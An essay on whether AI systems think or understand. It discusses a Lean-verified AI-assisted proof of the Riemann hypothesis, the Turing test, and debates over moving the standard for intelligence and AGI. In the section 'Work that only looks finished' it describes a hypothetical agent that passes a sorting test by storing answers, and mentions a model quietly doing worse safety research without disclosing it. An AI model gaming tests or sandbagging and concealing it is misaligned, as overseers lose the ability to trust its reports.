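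The kernel establishes only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. An author could define a term so that a famous conjecture became trivially true. Lean has also had bugs, including some that Aaronson says allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted eight days before Alpöge's release:

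- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Other people answered all four about the Riemann proof within about a day. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same as the Riemann hypothesis stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also passed several separately written checkers. Mint adds that two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, which answers the worry about bugs.

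Dr Fox's audience accepted nonsense because he delivered it well. The Riemann code, by contrast, was untidy. Alpöge wrote that it "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. A human referee might have given up on it after a page, but the untidiness did not affect the check.

On the day of the release, Aaronson noted that researchers had retracted several AI results that came without a Lean certificate, but had not yet had to retract any that came with one. Prose proofs written by people can also contain errors. The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

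### The code and the words around it

Lean certifies the code, not any explanation published with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They showed that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match its written proof. A reader who trusted the written proof because the code had passed would be trusting an argument that Lean hadn't checked.

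Alpöge avoided this by not publishing a written proof, but he posted a four-page note about the work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that in a footnote he admitted he wasn't yet an expert in the parts of the argument Claude had worked out. He based his account of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". He relied on the code to settle any doubt.

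Alpöge also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which The Algorithmic Bridge quotes him as calling an "unreadable travesty of slop". Many outlets reported the page count as fact, but Business Standard says he later called it a joke and apologised for the confusion. He did say he couldn't have produced anything readable.

The same collaboration produced correct code and a summary that may be nonsense. Someone who had only the summary would have learned very little, because a model could write equally impressive paragraphs about advanced number theory whether or not it had a valid proof, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Code that didn't prove the theorem would have had practically no chance of passing all the checks, so the likelihood ratio for correctness is enormous.

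### From a correct proof to an able prover

Alpöge chose the approach. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced this technique with a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, proposing √X links for a sum of length X. In the note, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge expects this line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He says that there were tens of such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

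Claude can't have simply recited the proof, because no proof was known. It had presumably read most of the results that the proof builds on, though. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Human mathematicians also build proofs from results they have read. Terence Tao of UCLA had said in March, in an interview quoted by Understanding AI, that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. It will be hard to tell how much of the argument is new in either sense until people have studied it.

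A sceptic has a better alternative than recitation, which is trial and error. A model can propose thousands of flawed arguments and keep only the one that passes, as Hindustan Times points out. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 attempts. A verified success can therefore come from a model that is wrong 999 times out of 1,000. This matters to the doctor with a perplexing case because she sees one answer and has no checker to reject it if it is wrong.

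But trial and error alone can't explain a proof of this size. Even a 20-step proof with 100 plausible moves at each step would have 100^20, or 10^40, possible sequences. A computer testing a billion a second since the Big Bang would have got through about 4 × 10^26. Checking each step in Lean would cut the search enormously if it showed which steps led towards the theorem, but it shows only whether a step is valid, and there are endless valid steps that don't help. Something had to pick out the promising ones, and by Alpöge's account Claude did much of this.

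The verified proof rules out the possibility that Claude only sounded correct, and makes it implausible that Claude was merely reciting. It doesn't settle whether producing a proof amounts to understanding it. If understanding is an ability, then finding the right steps in an unfamiliar problem is a large part of understanding number theory, and the proof is strong evidence that Claude has at least that part. If understanding requires a suitable inner model, the ability makes such a model likely, but someone would have to look for it. If understanding requires experience, the proof is hardly evidence at all.

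### Who understood the proof?

Alpöge understood his own strategy and the simpler case that inspired it, but he says he hasn't mastered the rest. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medalist at Oxford, said no human yet fully understands the proof. Buzzard went further, saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes*, 2026).

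Perhaps Alpöge and Claude understood it together. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, compared them to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. Together they could do something Alpöge couldn't do alone. But if understanding means seeing how the parts fit together, the pair could still lack it, even though one of them knows the strategy and the other found the steps.

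That leaves Claude, and the doubtful summary isn't strong evidence against it, since a model can add correctly and still misreport how it adds. Questions that the code doesn't answer directly would be more informative. In 1936, for example, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that resembles Riemann's in important respects but breaks the pattern he predicted. Any proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore fail somewhere when applied to their function. A system that understood the proof should be able to say where it fails and why, and a mathematician could check the reply.

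Most of the mathematicians who reacted to the proof were more concerned with their own understanding than with Claude's. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta that the real question in mathematics is "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all". In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed three results announced that day in order of how "digested" they were and put this one last. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* also quotes him as comparing the achievement to strip-mining, which yields all the fruits but leaves the landscape barren. Maynard was "super excited" but told The New York Times that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

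These reactions follow a view in the American mathematician William Thurston's 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. In a passage that The New Indian Express quotes, Thurston measured mathematicians' success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics", not by whether it meets a quota of theorems and proofs. A proof that nobody can follow has achieved little by this measure, but it may achieve a great deal once someone has explained it. Maynard thinks it could then rank among the greatest results in mathematics.

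Thurston's measure concerns what a proof does for other people, so it can't show whether the prover understood it. Aaronson tells a story about G. H. Hardy, who feared that his ship would sink and sent his colleagues a message falsely claiming to have proved the Riemann hypothesis. If Hardy had really found a proof and then drowned, other mathematicians would have learned nothing from it, yet he could have understood it perfectly.

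The mathematician Eugenia Cheng doubts that the AI's work is mathematics at all. In an Observer article quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a triumph for helicopters but have nothing to do with mountaineering. The comparison captures what people miss out on when they are handed a result. It describes how the proof works less well, because a helicopter skips the climb, whereas a Lean proof must include every logical step.

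A new proof used to be good evidence of understanding, because people could rarely find one without it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, argues that proofs lose value as a stand-in for human understanding once something can produce them without it. He wants universities to give credit for explanations of why an idea is natural to try, as they do for proofs. The same lesson applied to GPT-4's bar exam result, though the exam was much easier. An important difference is that a good exam mark didn't guarantee that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job, while a verified proof is exactly what someone who asked for a proof wanted.

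### Work that only looks finished

Most tasks have no check as complete as Lean's. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, to write a program that sorts lists, and supplies three lists to test it. The agent could write a general sorting method, or it could store the three sorted lists and return them when asked, as in a small version of Block's table. Both programs would pass the tests, and the agent could describe either one as finished with the same confidence.

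The programmer could tell them apart by trying a fourth list, which the stored answers wouldn't cover. If the program failed, that wouldn't prove that the agent misunderstood sorting, because an agent that finds a way round a test may have represented both the task and the test's weakness quite accurately. But the programmer would have learned not to rely on the agent's assurance that the work was finished.

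An agent can also give a false impression by leaving something out, as GPT-6 Astra did when it did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. The doctor could face a similar problem if she asked an agent to review her patient's records and the latest blood results were missing. A recommendation that didn't mention the gap might read just as well as one based on the full record. She has no equivalent of Lean for the diagnosis, but she can open the folder and see whether the results are there. She can also ask what a new test should show if the suggested diagnosis is right, and then order the test.

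## Whether the standard for thinking has been lowered or raised

People commonly complain either that the standard for thinking has been lowered to let machines in or that it is raised whenever a machine is about to meet it. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, mathematicians complained that they still didn't know why it was true. An AI enthusiast might call this an excuse, because the mathematicians had been asking for a proof. A sceptic might answer that enthusiasts are changing the subject by treating a correct proof as a sign of thought.

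### An easier question under the old word

Turing changed the question openly, replacing "Can machines think?" with the imitation game. Critics object that when a machine does well at the easier task, people tend to report that it thinks, and listeners take the word in its old sense. Suppose a hospital manager tells a doctor that a model "understands medicine", meaning that it passed an exam. The doctor takes the phrase as she would if it described a colleague. The manager hasn't lied, but the doctor now expects abilities that nobody has tested, such as noticing that blood results are missing and asking for them.

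Mark Halpern argues in The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* (2006) that the standard has been lowered. He quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who called an act intelligent if it accomplishes something that we would call intelligent in a human being. Simon concluded that a good chess program and a vehicle that can stay on the road are both intelligent. Halpern replies that almost any tool with a moderately complex function would then qualify. He imagines a man who knows no mathematics but owns the only table of sines in existence. The man sells instant answers, and his customers take him for a brilliant mathematician.

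This is a good objection to Simon's definition, but few defenders of machine intelligence now rely on such a loose one. Daily Nous quotes Chen, Belkin and colleagues as denying that a pocket calculator has general intelligence, however good it is at arithmetic. To show that they have also lowered the standard, a critic has to show that a wide range of abilities is also just an easier substitute for thinking.

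Turing also expected that by the end of the century people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Halpern finds this inconsistent, because Turing began by calling it absurd to settle whether machines can think with a Gallup poll and ended by looking forward to a change in how people talk.

Turing didn't say that the new usage would *make* machines think, so the inconsistency is smaller than Halpern suggests. But the forecast leaves open why usage would change. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by hand, and it passed to machines without anyone discovering anything about minds. "Thinking" could go the same way. Or people could start using the word because machines do things that they can't explain otherwise. A poll would give the same result in both cases. (The date was wrong in any event. Halpern wrote in 2006 that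 educated opinion seemed to be moving in the opposite direction.)

### Smarter machines or easier judges

If a judge can't tell a machine from a person, the machine may have become more like a person. Lanier argues in *Mindless Thought Experiments* that Turing overlooked another possibility, that the person has become more like a machine. In *You Are Not a Gadget*, as quoted in The New Atlantis, he writes that you can't tell whether a machine has got smarter or you have "just lowered your own standards".

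Lanier's best example is the credit rating. People change their financial habits to suit a simple scoring program, and the program then looks wise. He also thinks people most readily believe a program is intelligent when they least understand the problem. They would throw out software that gave silly advice about a household budget, but they may accept software that teaches children, because nobody knows very well how children learn.

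Halpern describes a 1991 contest in which judges made allowances of this kind. One judge misspelled "tough" as "topugh", and a program mechanically repeated the mistake in its reply. The judge took this for teasing, apologised for his typing and asked his partner not to throw his errors back at him. At the same contest, three judges decided that Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, was a machine. Some of them thought no human could know so much.

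Lanier is right about any single result, because a pass depends on both the machine's performance and the judge's standard. But researchers can separate the two by keeping one fixed. If judges had become easy to please, they should now accept an old program like ELIZA, but Jones and Bergen's judges took it for the human far less often than they did GPT-4.5. Judges may still be looking for the wrong things, such as slang, but a general fall in standards wouldn't produce that gap, and it couldn't explain a proof that passes in Lean, where no judge's impression counts.

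His point about people adapting to machines is harder to answer. If doctors learned to write their notes in the form a diagnostic program handles best, its accuracy would rise even if the program hadn't improved. A hospital could check for this by running the program again on notes written before anyone used it.

### Who gains from the word

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that the vocabulary serves the people who sell the technology. They write that "AI" is a marketing term and doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies (quoted in Creative Good's *Let's call AI something else*, 2025). Bender (2026) traces the marketing to the term's first use, in a proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label to tie together a mixture of research problems and appeal to a funder. Bender told GeekWire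 that the name "sells the tech as more than it is". When someone calls a transcription program artificial intelligence, buyers may imagine that it can do much more than transcribe recordings.

A seller's interest in a claim is a reason to ask for evidence, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Drug companies profit from saying that their drugs work, and many of them do.

The argument is stronger when someone stands to gain directly from deciding that a word applies. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to last until OpenAI said it had reached AGI. When the companies revised their contract in October 2025, they sensibly agreed that a panel of experts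 would have to verify any such announcement. The experts will still need a definition of AGI.

### Whatever machines haven't done yet

The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the best-known version of the opposite complaint around 1970. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but according to his *CV*, he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

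The two versions describe different problems. The misquotation is about which achievements a research field gets credit for. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, observed that successful programs soon became ordinary parts of the businesses that used them, which left AI researchers with only the failures. This "AI effect" may be unfair to the researchers, but software can lose the label "AI" without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. Tesler's original version is about intelligence itself. If intelligence is whatever machines can't do, then by definition no machine can ever have it, and there is no need to test for it. Tesler blamed people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and said they treat animals the same way.

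Researchers who study animals have their own names for this. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for rejecting in advance the idea that animals have humanlike mental abilities. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for comparing animals with an idealised human who reasons everything through, when real people rely heavily on habit and rules of thumb.

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro argues that critics of language models make both mistakes. He studies insects, and he cites an experiment in which bumblebees learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar by watching another bee. When they tried it alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen the other bee move, so they weren't merely copying. Gilestro says critics responded to findings like this by insisting that insects only follow simple rules.

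His example of anthropofabulation is the reaction to early chatbots that said "strawberry" contains two r's. Many people took this as proof that the chatbots understood nothing. But a language model receives pieces of words, not letters, and people have comparable limits. Hardly anyone can multiply 347 by 892 at a glance, and nobody concludes from this that people can't think.

Gilestro's most extreme case is that of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved young woman. In 1772, eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her and attested that she had written the poems that bore her name. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Nothing she wrote could have changed his mind, because he had already judged her by his view of Africans. Gilestro compares only the form of this reasoning with arguments against machine understanding, and even that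 comparison has a limit. The examiners had addressed the obvious rival explanation for the poems, that someone else had written them, but nobody has ruled out training on human writing as a rival explanation for a language model's fluency.

In the debate about language models, Chen and colleagues describe "hypotheses that retreat before each new success" as dogma, not science. But sceptics aren't the only people who add requirements. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI would arrive when AIs could learn continuously. The blog post *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* notes that he didn't seem to have singled out that gap before.

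### When a test turns out to be a poor sign

Chess was once a standard example of thinking. Scientific American notes that it suddenly mattered less after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. There was a good reason for this apparent retreat. People who play chess at that level have to plan and to recognise what matters in a position, because they can look at only a few continuations. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so it needed those abilities less.

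In terms of the odds formula, people had assumed that a system without broad intelligence would have almost no chance of beating a world champion. Deep Blue showed that such a system could do it, so the likelihood ratio was much smaller than they had thought. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, and as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* puts it, even the cleverest chess program couldn't find its way to city hall. People could therefore reach this conclusion without any prejudice against machines.

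Sceptics lose credibility if they keep using this defence. Someone who said that only a thinking being could win at chess, then at Go, then at a mathematics olympiad, has been wrong three times about which tasks require thought. That is a reason to give little weight to their fourth prediction, though it doesn't prove that machines think.

The defence also worked for chess partly because a different machine achieved each early success. Deep Blue played chess and AlphaGo played Go, so it was easy to believe that each had its own shortcut. A single language model can converse, pass a bar exam, write software and prove theorems. To explain this away, a sceptic needs either a separate shortcut for each task or one shortcut for all of them. The more tasks a single shortcut covers, the harder it is to say how it differs from a general ability.

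### Being wrong and being disingenuous

People can therefore change a standard, for good reasons or bad, without being dishonest. They are dishonest only if they know they have changed it and hide the fact.

In 1987 the computer scientist Peter Wegner wrote, in a passage Halpern quotes, that we can say computers understand or that they don't, depending on what we mean by "understanding". He chose to say they do because he found that a more exciting starting point for research. This is a strange reason to believe something, but Wegner published it, so he wasn't deceiving anyone. If a salesman had followed Wegner and told hospitals that scientists had *discovered* that computers understand medicine, he would have been disingenuous. A nurse who repeated the salesman's claim in good faith would only have been mistaken.

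The same distinction applies to sceptics. Suppose a professor promised in 2015 to credit any machine that passed a Turing test, and now says she never took the test seriously. If she remembers the promise, she is being disingenuous. But many people who were unimpressed when GPT-4.5 passed had made no such promise, and Block had published his objection in 1981. Gilestro accepts that many philosophers rejected the test long before any machine passed it. When critics accuse sceptics as a group of moving the goalposts, they may be comparing what one person said in 1990 with what someone else says now.

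### Three questions about a changed standard

We can rarely see people's motives, but we can examine their standards. These questions help to separate an honest revision from an excuse:

1. Did they state the standard before they knew the result?
2. Do people meet it?
3. If they have changed it, do they have a reason besides the result?

The first two questions come from Gilestro, who also asks for a criterion that somebody could test. The second question rules out standards that people would also fail, such as never making things up or never relying on what one has read. But it doesn't mean that the same exam result must be equally convincing from a person and a machine.

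The essay *Summits and Goalposts* defends the first question with an example from astronomy. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe kept adding small circles to the planets' paths. The circles accounted for what they had already seen but predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called the first research programme degenerating and the second progressive.

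The modern example in *Summits and Goalposts* is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019. Chollet had defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and he chose puzzles that people find easy. The best models at the time solved about 5% of them. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024, and a harder second version remained difficult for AI models for roughly another year. A third version, which requires a player to explore and set goals, appeared in March 2026. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on it when the essay appeared. The essay argues that introducing these harder versions isn't moving the goalposts, since each one specifies in advance what success would be.

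That seems right as a defence of Chollet's honesty. But a designer who looks for puzzles that people can solve and models can't will keep finding them as long as any exist. A low score on the newest version therefore shows that a gap remains, but not that it matters more than the gaps models have already closed.

The mathematicians who wanted to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true also do well on these questions. William Thurston stated their standard in 1994, and mathematicians who write good proofs often meet it.

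Gilestro goes further and treats a position as defective if no evidence could change it. This is a fair demand of a prediction, such as that no model will ever solve a truly new problem. It is less fair to Block and Searle, who were arguing about what intelligence and understanding are. A better argument could refute their claims, though no test result could. Test results also couldn't refute the opposing claim that intelligence consists entirely in intelligent behaviour, so if this is a fault, both sides share it.

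### A sceptic's standard and a believer's

Halpern is a useful case because he said publicly in 2006 what he would count as a sign of thinking. He wanted replies that respond to the thought in a remark and not just to its wording, and he suggested that judges penalise a machine for repeating a question's key words. He admired Clay's answer to a judge who asked if she was familiar with *Hamlet*. She described a college kid whose mother had married his father's murderer, without using any of the judge's words. People meet this standard, and language models now meet it too.

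But Halpern also wrote that a machine could pass and still not be intelligent. He thought that machines only preserve the results of their makers' intelligence, and that a machine would have to become independent of its makers to count as intelligent. He said this beforehand, so he hasn't changed his standard. But he traces a machine's achievements back through every mathematician since the Babylonians, and we could trace a living mathematician's achievements back the same way. Until he explains how much independence he requires, we can't tell whether people have enough.

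In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term AGI. They say it originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues rely on benchmark scores instead.

Google DeepMind had described AGI in similar terms in 2025, so Chen and colleagues didn't invent their human-based definition just for this argument. People meet this standard if it doesn't require one person to master every field. Chen told Johnson that critics often expect AGI to know everything, which no individual does.

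The third question is harder for Chen and colleagues, because they drop some things that other definitions include, such as forming one's own goals. They argue that the Oracle of Delphi, if it gave accurate answers whenever someone asked, would be intelligent even though it never did anything unprompted. This argument has the advantage of not depending on how well language models perform. But in the discussion at Daily Nous, Will Conner objected that they hardly engage with the opposing view, on which a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. Someone who holds that view won't agree that the oracle has *general* intelligence. So Chen and colleagues chose one of the less demanding definitions available and defended part of the choice rather thinly, though their article makes clear what they left out.

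Their critics have to answer the same questions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite resistance to systematic failure as one criterion, but people make systematic errors too, as optical illusions show. They also wrote that language models struggle with long-horizon reasoning, and that the models' proofs of open problems came mainly from searching and recombining known techniques. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against the claim about long-horizon reasoning. If they now decided that long proofs had never been relevant, they would need a reason other than the proof itself.

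### Without a single scale

Both charges assume that there is one bar for thinking, which people can raise or lower. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel deny this. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Combining the enormous number of goals and environments into a single score requires deciding how much each one counts, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such choice is arbitrary.

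The invented scores below show how much can depend on the weights.

| | Solving maths problems | Diagnosing from written notes | Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | Average, equal weights | Average, weights of 60%, 30% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 80 | 95 | 75 | 63.5 |
| AI system | 95 | 85 | 10 | 63.3 | 83.5 |

The person ranks higher under equal weights and the AI system ranks higher under the second set, although neither has changed. Someone who preferred the second set could accuse a defender of equal weights of raising the standard, and the defender could reply that the standard had been too low.

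We can't avoid the choice by using human beings as the measure either, because "human-level" intelligence gives special weight to what our species happens to do well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and that people can't detect electric fields in water.

They suggest that we call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. A strange intelligence may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. Researchers can, for example, alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference but an image classifier mislabels it. Critics took this to mean that the classifier had never learned what the object was. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that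 people can't see, so they had learned something real about the pictures, though not what a person would have learned.

Believers could use this view to dismiss every foolish mistake as strangeness, and sceptics could use it to dismiss every success as an isolated skill. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that one failure or success proves little on its own, so failure across a wide range of tasks would still count against a system.

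Their case also depends on how closely different abilities are correlated. If the models best at mathematics were nearly always best at diagnosis and everything else, the weight given to each ability would rarely change the ranking, and a single scale would be a reasonable approximation for comparing models. It could still mislead anyone comparing a model with a person, whose strengths may follow a different pattern.

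A hospital can set a standard for a particular job without a general scale. It can decide how often a model must be right about liver disease, and whether the model must point out missing blood results, before any doctor relies on its advice.
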